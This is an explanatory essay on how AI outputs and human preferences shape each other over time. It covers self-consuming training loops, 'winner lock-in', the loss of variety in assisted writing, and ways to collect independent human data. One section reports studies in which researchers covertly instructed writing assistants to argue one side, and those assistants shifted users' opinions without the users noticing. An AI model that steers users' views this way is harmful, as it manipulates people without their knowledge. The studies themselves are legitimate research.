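Like an editor's sense of good prose, a rater's idea of a good answer may come from earlier models. If raters expect a summary at the end of every answer because earlier chatbots always added one, they will tend to pick answers with summaries, and the next chatbot trained on their choices will add them too.

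Most mathematical work on these loops assumes that preferences stay fixed. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) summarises a finding by Ferbach and colleagues (2024) that a model repeatedly trained on the outputs people choose gradually moves toward whatever they like most. This can destroy variety, but the outcome still reflects people's preferences. Zhang and colleagues show that this result can fail when two models train on each other's outputs. Adding more human-chosen data to one model can then make it fit its own users less well, even though their preferences haven't changed.

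### A loop in which preferences move

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, let the preferences change as well. In each round, the model generates K candidates. Each candidate has features, such as its topic or tone, and the user scores it by how well those features match her preferences. She then picks one, with a probability proportional to

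e^(τ × score),

where τ sets how strongly the scores affect her choice. If τ is 5 and two candidates score 0.55 and 0.45, she picks the first 62% of the time.

The developer trains the next model on many such choices, mixed with reference data, which is real data from a fixed distribution. If L is again the synthetic share of the training set,

next model = L × chosen outputs + (1 − L) × reference data.

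Users see what the new model produces, and their preferences move a fraction k of the way toward its average output:

next preferences = (1 − k) × preferences + k × average features of the next model's output.

This is the same kind of drift as in the earlier calculation with a moving human baseline, except that people's preferences move instead of their writing.

In an invented example, a model writes only sports and business articles, and 80% of them are about sports. Users slightly prefer business, scoring it 0.55 and sports 0.45. The developer uses no reference data, τ is 5, and users choose from many candidates. The table compares fixed preferences with preferences that move a tenth of the way toward the model in each round.

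| Round | Sports share, fixed preferences | Sports share, drifting preferences | Score for sports, drifting preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% | 0.45 |
| 1 | 71% | 71% | 0.48 |
| 3 | 47% | 64% | 0.51 |
| 5 | 25% | 71% | 0.54 |
| 10 | 3% | 99.8% | 0.70 |

Users with fixed preferences get the business articles they wanted. Users with drifting preferences start to correct the model, but they see so many sports articles that they come to prefer sports before the correction is complete. Their choices then push the model back toward sports. The final model reflects what the first model happened to write more than what its users first wanted.

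A developer who tracked user satisfaction would see nothing wrong. The articles' average score rises from 0.47 to 0.70 by round 10 and eventually reaches the maximum of 1. By then the users like exactly what the model produces, as in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's echo chamber.

Wei and colleagues prove that, without reference data, any possible output can end up as the only one the model produces, with users' preferences matching it perfectly. They call this process "winner lock-in". Larger candidate sets speed it up because users can be more selective. If two outputs have the same features, users can't tell them apart and both can survive, so in practice the winner is more likely to be a type of article than a single text.

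The proof covers only cases in which one output already dominates and users already like it. If the outputs have no features in common, for example, the proof requires the winning output to make up more than 87.5% of what the model produces at the start. The evidence that a smaller lead can be enough comes from simulations and examples like the one above.

### What fixed reference data can do

Reference data works against lock-in by adding the same mixture of outputs to the training set in every round. Wei and colleagues prove that, with enough reference data, the system reaches the same end state from any starting point, so an early accident has no lasting effect.

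The proof requires a very large share of reference data. With τ at 5, the value Wei and colleagues use in their experiments, chosen outputs must make up less than about one in ten billion training items. Even if users chose almost at random, the limit would be one in six. They describe these bounds as conservative, and much less reference data can suffice in practice.

In the sports and business example, suppose the reference data is split evenly between the two topics. If it makes up half of each training set, the model can still settle at either 73% or 27% sports articles, depending on where it starts. It always settles at an even split only if there is more than 2.5 times as much reference data as chosen output, or at least 71% of the training set.

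All of this assumes that the reference data doesn't drift. Wei and colleagues have the developer collect fresh reference samples in each round, but always from the same distribution. This assumption is common for fresh human data but harder to justify here, because the paper is about the model's influence on people. If people's tastes move toward the model, the articles they write may move too.

In the example, suppose 90% of the training set is reference data and 10% is chosen output, which is well within the safe range. If some of the reference articles follow the last model, only the rest stabilize the system. Once more than about 72% of the reference articles follow the model, the stabilizing part is less than 2.5 times the chosen output, and the two end states return even though the developer is still adding 90% human data. Hardt's result on stable signals has the same limit.

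### Experiments with simulated users

Wei and colleagues tested the loop on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, such as airplanes and cats. In each of 20 rounds, an image model generated 10,000 pictures, and a program that applied the choice rule selected 5,000 of them for the next round of training. When the simulated users initially preferred airplanes, the share of airplanes rose from about 10% to over 95%. Cats came to dominate in the same way when the users initially preferred them.

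When half of the training data was real, the share of airplanes settled at around 50%. With 90% real data, all ten categories stayed close to equal, whichever preference the users started with. Another type of image model shifted more slowly and produced about 59% airplanes after ten rounds without real data.

The researchers repeated the test with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and news texts in four categories: world affairs, sports, business, and science and technology. Simulated users who preferred sports drove the share of sports texts above 90% in ten rounds, and those who preferred science and technology had the same effect on that category. GPT-2 reproduced its training data less accurately than the theory assumes. Even when it was trained only on an equal mixture of the four categories, it didn't produce them equally.

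These experiments are good evidence that repeated choices can make the preferred output displace everything else, but weak evidence about changing preferences, because the simulated users began with an extreme preference and k was only 0.01. At that rate, preferences can move at most 18% of the way toward the model in 20 rounds. Wei and colleagues attribute the differences between runs to the share of reference data, not to changes in preference. When they raised k to 0.3, airplanes took over more slowly, because the users' preferences at first moved toward the varied pictures the model was still producing.

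The paper also proposes a way to protect rare categories by choosing which reference data to collect. To keep frogs, horses, ships and trucks each above 8% of the output, the method drew 97% of the reference images from those four categories. It met the target when a third of the training set was real, while an even mixture fell short when half was real. The same method narrowly missed its target for world news with GPT-2. It also requires developers to list the rare categories in advance, so it can't be used to protect a style or opinion they haven't noticed.

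### Writing assistants that change opinions

The best evidence on whether real preferences change concerns opinions. The earlier example of a one-sided writing assistant comes from *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023). In that study, 1,506 participants in the United States wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone, and the rest saw suggested continuations from GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue that social media is either good or bad.

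People given either the favourable or the critical assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue in its direction. Their posts shifted by half a standard deviation on average (d = 0.5). Some participants may have accepted suggestions to finish quickly, but the effect was still 0.34 among those who spent four to six minutes on the task. These participants wrote most of their sentences without accepting any suggested text.

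In a survey after the task, 45% of people with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. These effects were smaller than those in the posts, at d = 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one. The two assistant groups therefore differed by about 0.4 standard deviations solely because their assistants had different instructions, and to that extent their answers were not independent signal.

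Most participants didn't think the assistant had influenced them. The researchers also asked participants what they had believed before the task, and those answers had shifted toward the assistant's position by 14% of a standard deviation. So developers can't rely on raters to report how much their own views have changed.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues published a larger study in *Science Advances* in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes its two experiments, which had 2,582 participants in total. In the first, GPT-3.5 suggested text in favour of standardized testing, and participants' views moved toward that position by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Views shifted even among the roughly 30% who accepted no suggestions. These participants chose not to accept suggestions, so they may differ from the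 control group in other ways.

The second experiment measured opinions weeks beforehand, so it didn't have to rely on participants' memory. The topics were the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. People who wrote with a biased version of GPT-4 moved toward its position, while the control group did not move. Warning people about the bias before or after they wrote made no difference.

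This replication is strong but not independent, since four of the six researchers had also worked on the 2023 study. Both studies measured opinions shortly after a single writing task. According to Dolan, it isn't known whether the shift lasts for weeks or grows with repeated use. So k is unknown for opinions as well as for writing.

AI can also change judgments that aren't political. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people decided whether a group of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw a biased AI system's answer. They changed their answer in about 33% of the trials in which the AI disagreed, and interacting with the AI made their own judgments more biased.

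Warnings do seem to help in some tasks. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* had people classify tissue samples with the help of an AI that made systematic mistakes, then without it. A warning reduced how much of the AI's bias they took on. Perhaps warnings help more when people can check the AI's answer against what they see, which is harder with an argument about the death penalty.

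### Whether heavy users prefer AI text

Opinions about fracking differ from preferences between answers, which matter more directly for training data. No published study seems to have directly tested whether people who use AI a lot come to prefer text that resembles its output.

The closest evidence comes from *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), in which expert raters compared AI and human answers to 50 requests for advice on Reddit. They rated the AI answers higher on every measure, and their previous use of language models had little effect on their ratings overall. This counts slightly against the idea that heavy use creates a taste for AI text. But the researchers did not assign anyone to use AI, and previous use could affect the gap between ratings of AI and human answers even if it had little effect on ratings overall.

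Raters in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) tended to prefer AI-improved versions of scientific texts, especially for clarity and excitement. They disagreed more about which versions seemed authentic or trustworthy. The reported results don't link these preferences to the raters' own AI use. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text* (2025) shows that heavy users can become good at recognising AI text, but it doesn't show whether they like it. Raters in the advice study often identified the AI answers and still preferred them, so recognising AI text doesn't necessarily put people off.

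A preference for AI text does not by itself show that using chatbots has changed people's taste. Developers train chatbots to write what raters like, so people might have preferred the same text before they ever used one. To show that use changes taste, researchers would have to randomly assign people to different chatbots for several months and then have them rate unlabeled texts.

### Learning or drift

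People can also have good reasons to change their preferences. A rater who learns from a chatbot that a familiar proof contains an error is right to mark that proof down. Someone who has read many clear explanations may reasonably lose patience with obscure ones. Wei and colleagues' equations can't separate justified changes from unjustified ones, because the users in them move toward the model's average output whether it is good or bad.

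One way to separate learning from drift is to change the model. People who learned something true would have learned the same thing from another accurate model or a good textbook, while people who only drifted would have moved elsewhere with a different model. The participants in the social media experiment moved in opposite directions depending on their assistant, which looks like drift. But the question has reasonable arguments on both sides, and each assistant mostly offered one side, so some people may have learned something real from an incomplete case. A further test would be to show each group the other side's arguments and see whether the two groups' views converge again.

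Jakesch and colleagues doubt that new information explains the whole effect. Participants' posts leaned toward the assistant's position from the first sentence, whereas persuasion should have built up gradually. This is only modest evidence, since people could read a suggestion before finishing their first sentence.

For a better comparison, Williams-Ceci and colleagues gave one group the AI's arguments as a list before they wrote. The list changed people's views less than the writing assistant did, so something about writing with the suggestions must have added to the effect. People may have paid more attention to arguments that appeared while they wrote. They may also have inferred their opinions from what they had just written, as psychologists have found in other settings.

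*Reactive Writers* (2026) describes a change in the writing process that could contribute to human preferences following the model's. People who write with inline suggestions spend less effort recalling their own ideas and more on evaluating and extending the suggested ones. They may think carefully about every suggestion and still never consider an argument they would have remembered without it.

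Warnings are another possible test, because a person who is weighing evidence should trust a source less after learning that it is biased. The warnings in the second writing experiment had no such effect, but *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that people can discount what a chatbot tells them. In that experiment, 2,144 Americans discussed economic policy with ChatGPT, which tried to persuade them of economists' consensus view. It was less persuasive when people had read that it was biased toward the opposing party.

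Resistance doesn't necessarily show careful thought, though. The researchers had told ChatGPT to remain truthful, so some people may have rejected a sound argument because of a party label. To distinguish careful thought from a reaction to the label, an experiment would need to vary the arguments' quality as well as the warning. People who are learning should respond more to good arguments than to bad ones.

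A developer can learn more about what people want from their considered preferences than from ones they have drifted into. But considered preferences may be a poor check on the model that led to them, just as the answers about Australia's capital that people got from a chatbot may be a poor check on that chatbot.

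## Collecting human data that stays independent

A developer who wants to correct a model needs human data that the model has not shaped. The simplest source is an archive saved before ChatGPT's release, which avoids both the direct and indirect routes of AI influence. Including the archive in every round of training also gives the models a fixed reference point.

An old date on a web page doesn't prove that the text is old, because people keep editing pages. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin, 2026) cites studies that found AI-generated text in Wikipedia, newspapers and scientific papers. A developer therefore needs a copy saved at the time, and even that may contain machine-translated text.

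Developers also can't extend an archive to cover later events, words or views, or to fill its gaps. If it contains few letters by nurses, they can't go back to 2021 and ask for more.

### Proof of human authorship

For newer text, a developer needs some assurance that a person wrote it. The Authors Guild's *Human Authored FAQ* describes one certification scheme. Authors verify their identity, sign a legal declaration for each book and receive a registration number that anyone can look up. Authors outside the Guild pay $10 per title. The Guild doesn't test the books, because it knows of no truly reliable way to detect AI text. It relies instead on a yearly limit on new titles, reports from readers and the threat of legal action.

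These measures make it riskier to pass off machine text as human, so they reduce losses through the direct route. They don't prevent losses through the indirect route, because the Guild's revised definition still allows AI brainstorming and outlining as long as no AI-generated text appears in the book. The labels that Baumann and colleagues recommend, which preserve a record of a text's origin through collection and training, would have the same limit.

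Keystroke records are stronger evidence of who wrote a text. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) recorded typing and attempts to paste while people worked on stories online. They dropped 40 of 467 stories, counting later versions that built on suspect texts. Some participants had admitted using AI, and some text had appeared without any typing. Several unconnected participants had ignored the prompt and written about a dragon and a world without pain, which made the researchers suspect a common source.

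The dragon stories show that an unlikely coincidence can reveal dependence that doesn't appear in typing records. But removing stories because they resemble one another makes the remaining collection look more diverse, so collectors who do this should report diversity both with and without the removed stories.

Typing records can't show where an idea came from. Participants in Rajendhran and colleagues' experiment wrote their stories in person from AI outlines, and they would have passed any keystroke check.

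### Writing without AI present

Writing done under supervision, as in an exam room, is probably much more independent than text from the web, because people can't use AI while they write. It may not be fully independent, since earlier contact with AI can still affect how they write.

Collecting this data is also expensive. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) paid people $5, plus any bonuses, to write a story of 250 to 350 words online. Their software blocked other browser tabs and pasting from outside, and they discarded sessions in which people wrote with suspiciously few pauses and corrections. At $5 for 300 words, a billion words would cost about $17 million and a trillion about $17 billion, so nobody is likely to replace web text this way.

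Smaller collections are affordable. At the same rate, 250 stories would cost $1,250, and Gilestro's example suggests that so few documents can teach a model a rare behaviour. A style or a point of view may be harder to learn, but a developer could at least use a few thousand supervised texts to find out what a model is missing.

Collectors also have to pay for work they can't use. For a writing experiment in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026) recruited 419 people, but only 247 passed an attention check and produced two essays of at least 40 words. The researchers think this was probably because of automated respondents. People who accept such work may also write differently from everyone else, and assigned topics won't produce the complaints to landlords or messages to old friends that people write for their own reasons.

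### People with little exposure

Another option is to collect text from people who rarely use AI, but they are not a random sample. In Jo and Raghavan's experiments, one participant was a novelist who objected to AI in creative writing on principle, while others found its suggestions poor. A collector can give more weight to underrepresented ages or occupations, but this won't correct for differences in taste that led people to avoid AI.

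Exposure is also hard to verify. People may forget or conceal their chatbot use, and few notice which words they have picked up from a chatbot. With permission, a collector could check chatbot accounts and browsing records, which are more reliable evidence of use than a questionnaire. But those records wouldn't show how much AI text someone had read unknowingly, or which words they had learned from colleagues who use AI.

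Recording participants' exposure to AI is worthwhile even if the record is incomplete. In Jo and Raghavan's story study, participants who kept more AI text had reported more experience of writing with AI, with an average score of 1.84 compared with 1.26 for those who kept less. People who like AI text may both use AI more and keep more of what it writes, so this doesn't show that experience made them rely on AI.

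A developer can correct some of a model's factual errors without using prose, by training on data such as temperature readings, election results and hospital survival rates. These don't depend on the words people use to describe them. Records of what people do, such as purchases or routes, are less independent of AI because people may have followed a chatbot's advice, just as professional Go players adopted moves from AI programs. A model can't learn how people write from either kind of record.

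### Paying people to be original

Developers can also try to change how people use AI, so that ordinary assisted writing stays more varied. Jo and Raghavan tested whether people would make this change on their own if it paid. In one study, 200 people wrote short stories, and in the other, 400 people wrote 100- to 125-word sales pitches for a digital camera. The researchers randomly gave half of each group a chat assistant, which those participants had to use at least once. They also randomly assigned half to compete for originality bonuses and the other half to earn bonuses by meeting a standard of technical quality.

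AI assistance made texts more alike, significantly so in 19 of 28 embedding-based comparisons across both studies. Among people using AI, a bonus for originality made camera pitches significantly more varied on six of seven embedding measures. The stories mostly changed in the same direction, but those differences could be due to chance. Even with the bonus, texts written with AI were not as varied as those people wrote alone.

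The originality bonus seems to have worked mainly by making people keep less machine text. In the typical camera pitch, 87% of three-word sequences came from the AI when the bonus was for quality, compared with 67% when it was for originality. Both figures probably include ordinary phrases that the writers would have used anyway. The originality bonus restored some differences between people, but technical quality was slightly lower.

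A more original text isn't necessarily more independent of AI, since a writer may choose a setting only to avoid the one the assistant suggested. The experiment also compared a competition for scarce prizes with a standard that everyone could meet, so competition may have caused some of the effect.

In *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) call for tests of other changes, such as delaying AI use until people have had time to think of ideas. Jo and Raghavan's story writers had up to five minutes to plan before they could use AI, and their stories still converged. No group had AI from the start, so the delay may still have reduced the convergence.

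### Two assistants with different roles

Kumar and colleagues tested whether a second source of advice would help. Their 247 participants each had five minutes to write an argumentative essay and another five to write a creative one. Some worked alone, some used either Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2, and the rest used both models in different roles. For argumentative essays, one model raised counterarguments and the other focused on logic and evidence.

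| Assistance | Gain in essay quality (five-point scale) | Average similarity of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.735 |
| One assistant | +0.33 | 0.748 |
| Two assistants | +0.23 | 0.737 |

Both kinds of assistance clearly raised quality. People with one assistant had significantly more similar ideas than people working alone (p = 0.033), while people with two did not. But the difference between one assistant and two could be due to chance (p = 0.065), so this is only weak evidence that a second assistant preserves variety.

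If the effect is real, the experiment can't show whether it came from the second model or from the separate roles. Giving different people different models was apparently not enough, because the one-assistant group included users of both Claude and GPT-5.2.

People with AI support were also more likely to say that it had given them ideas they would not have had otherwise. So some of the variety in the two-assistant essays may have come from the models, as in the experiment with ChatGPT's example ideas.

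### Where a person enters an AI writing chain

Li and colleagues studied the opposite arrangement, in which AI does most of the work and a person contributes to one part. Each story began with a plan and a draft, then went through two rounds of review and revision. People did every step for some stories, GPT-4 Turbo did every step for others, and for the rest, people took one role and the AI took the others. The study involved 333 people and 427 stories, counting each draft and revision separately.

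The researchers measured diversity as 1 minus the average cosine similarity between a story and others written from the same prompt under the same arrangement. Diversity averaged 0.53 in the all-human chains and 0.19 in the all-AI chains. The table gives the results for final stories in the mixed chains.

| Human role | Diversity of final stories |
|---|---|
| Planning | 0.36 |
| Writing the draft | 0.28 |
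| Reviewing | 0.21 |
| Revising | 0.40 |

The paper's other results make clear that the 0.40 belongs to revising, although one sentence attributes it to reviewing. Chains in which humans did the planning, writing or revising had significantly more variety than the all-AI chains, though much less than the all-human ones. Human reviewers made almost no difference, since the AI could ignore their comments or carry them out in its usual way.

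Separate raters judged the all-AI stories more creative than the all-human ones, by 5.10 to 4.35 on a seven-point scale. Human planning increased diversity without a detectable loss of creativity. Stories with human revisers had the lowest creativity score of the mixed chains, at 4.54, although the differences between roles could be due to chance. People revised each story twice but planned it only once, and no AI changed the text after the last revision, so revisers had more opportunity than planners to affect the result.

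This experiment also helps show how much AI influence proof of authorship can miss. People wrote some of the drafts from an AI's plan. AI revision later reduced the diversity of those stories by 0.076, so the human drafts must have scored about 0.35. That is a third lower than the average for all-human chains, even though people wrote every word of the drafts. The loss may be smaller elsewhere, because every plan came from one model on a setting that makes its output less varied than usual.

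The final stories that AI wrote and revised from human plans were about as diverse as those human drafts, at 0.36. A developer who kept only human wording would still reject them and accept the drafts.

### Why writers won't solve this themselves

A writer who gives up AI loses time and perhaps quality, while everyone who uses later models benefits from the more varied training data. Baumann and colleagues model this problem mathematically, with people who work in pairs and share the benefit equally. Each person can work without AI, use AI or do nothing, and people gradually copy the most rewarding choice.

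In the model, AI takes less effort than human work, and its output is never better. Its quality also falls as more people use it:

value of AI work = value of human work − m × share of people using AI,

where m is the strength of model collapse. Let d be the effort that AI saves. If people would have done the work without AI, and m is more than 2d, the share of people who end up using AI is

2d / m,

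but the share that would give the highest average payoff is only

d / (2m).

People therefore use AI four times as much as would be best for them as a group. With the paper's illustrative values, human work is worth 4.5 and costs 2, AI work costs 1.5, and m is 2. Without AI, everyone works and gains 2.5. Once AI is available, half use it and the average gain falls to 2.25. If only one in eight used it, the average would be 2.53.

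In this example, someone who switches to AI saves 0.5 in effort. She and her partner each bear half of the drop in her work's quality, and she hardly notices the damage her use does to everyone else's AI. Baumann and colleagues prove that, for tasks people would have done without AI, AI always reduces average welfare when collapse is strong enough to leave a mixture of human and AI work. If collapse is weaker, everyone uses AI and the group may gain or lose. If nobody would have done the task without AI, the group gains.

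The model describes people who hand their work to AI, so it fits the direct route better than the indirect one. In the model, human work keeps the same value however many people use AI, which excludes any drift in what people produce themselves. If that drift occurs, the model may understate the loss.

Other assumptions could make the model overstate the loss. Raters in experiments by Kumar and colleagues and Li and colleagues preferred AI-assisted or AI-written work to unassisted work, but the model assumes that AI work is never better. The model also makes quality depend directly on current use, although developers can slow any decline by keeping archives and filtering new data. Nobody has measured m for real writing. The paper's claim that AI adoption will "assuredly" reduce welfare without intervention is therefore too strong.

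The model is more useful for explaining why a developer can't expect enough unassisted writing for free. The same equations imply that paying each person who works without AI 0.375, which is three quarters of the effort AI saves, would reduce AI use to the best level in the example. A real payment would also have to depend on some proof that people had worked without AI.

### A measurement plan

Before paying for large amounts of unassisted writing, a collector could measure how much AI changes it. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani point out that long-term studies of reliance on AI are lacking. The collector could follow 3,000 regular writers for two years and, with their permission, gather texts they wrote before ChatGPT's release to compare each person's later writing with their earlier work. Younger writers may have no such texts, so for them the collector would have to compare groups instead.

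The collector would randomly assign 1,000 people to each of three groups, pay one group to avoid chatbots, and give each of the other two a different assistant. The assistants would differ in harmless habits such as preferred words, common story settings and ways of organising an argument. Participants should know that the assistants differ. The assistants should not differ in their political positions, since writing assistants can change people's opinions.

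If the two assistant groups later write differently without help, the assistants caused the difference. Suppose a certain story setting appears in 24% of unassisted texts from the group whose assistant favours it and 18% from the other group. That six-point difference is not independent signal. Comparing both groups with the people who avoid chatbots would show the overall effect of using AI.

Some people told not to use chatbots will use them anyway, and the collector can't catch all of them. The analysis should therefore compare people by assigned group, whether or not they followed the rules. This will probably make the effect look smaller, but removing the people who broke the rules would leave groups that differed in more than their use of AI.

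Every three months, participants would write a text under supervision, without AI. Half of the people with assistants, chosen at random, would stop using them for a month beforehand to show how quickly any carryover fades. Everyone would also submit some ordinary writing, produced with whatever AI help their group is allowed, because this is closer to what developers collect from the web.

To measure the loss of rare cases, the collector would use an archive from before ChatGPT to list, say, 500 words, phrases and ideas that each appear in about one in 1,000 comparable texts. The list should be fixed before the study begins. Each group would produce 4,000 supervised texts a year, so a typical item would appear only about four times, too few to study separately, but all 500 together would appear about 2,000 times. If one group used them 10% less often, its total would be 1,800, and the difference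 between the groups would be about three times its standard error if every appearance were independent. Some writers will use several of the items, so the real uncertainty would be larger, and the analysis should treat each writer, not each appearance, as the unit.

The archive texts need to match the new ones in topic, genre and length. Even then, a fall in all three groups could reflect ordinary language change or AI exposure that everyone shares. A larger fall in the groups with assistants would be evidence that AI caused the additional loss. The list can't include rare ideas newer than the archive, so coders who don't know which group a text came from should also count ideas that only one writer in each group mentions.

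People in different groups will still read the same websites and talk to one another, which will probably make the measured effect too small. Assigning whole workplaces to the same group would reduce this problem but require more participants. At Jo and Raghavan's base rate of $5 per text, the 12,000 supervised texts would cost $60,000 a year, not counting supervision, recruitment or the payments for avoiding chatbots.

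A developer could use the results to decide what kind of data to buy. If rare cases still appear in the supervised texts but not in people's ordinary writing, collecting text written without AI present could restore them. If they are disappearing from both, supervision won't be enough, and the developer will need archives or writers with much less exposure to AI.
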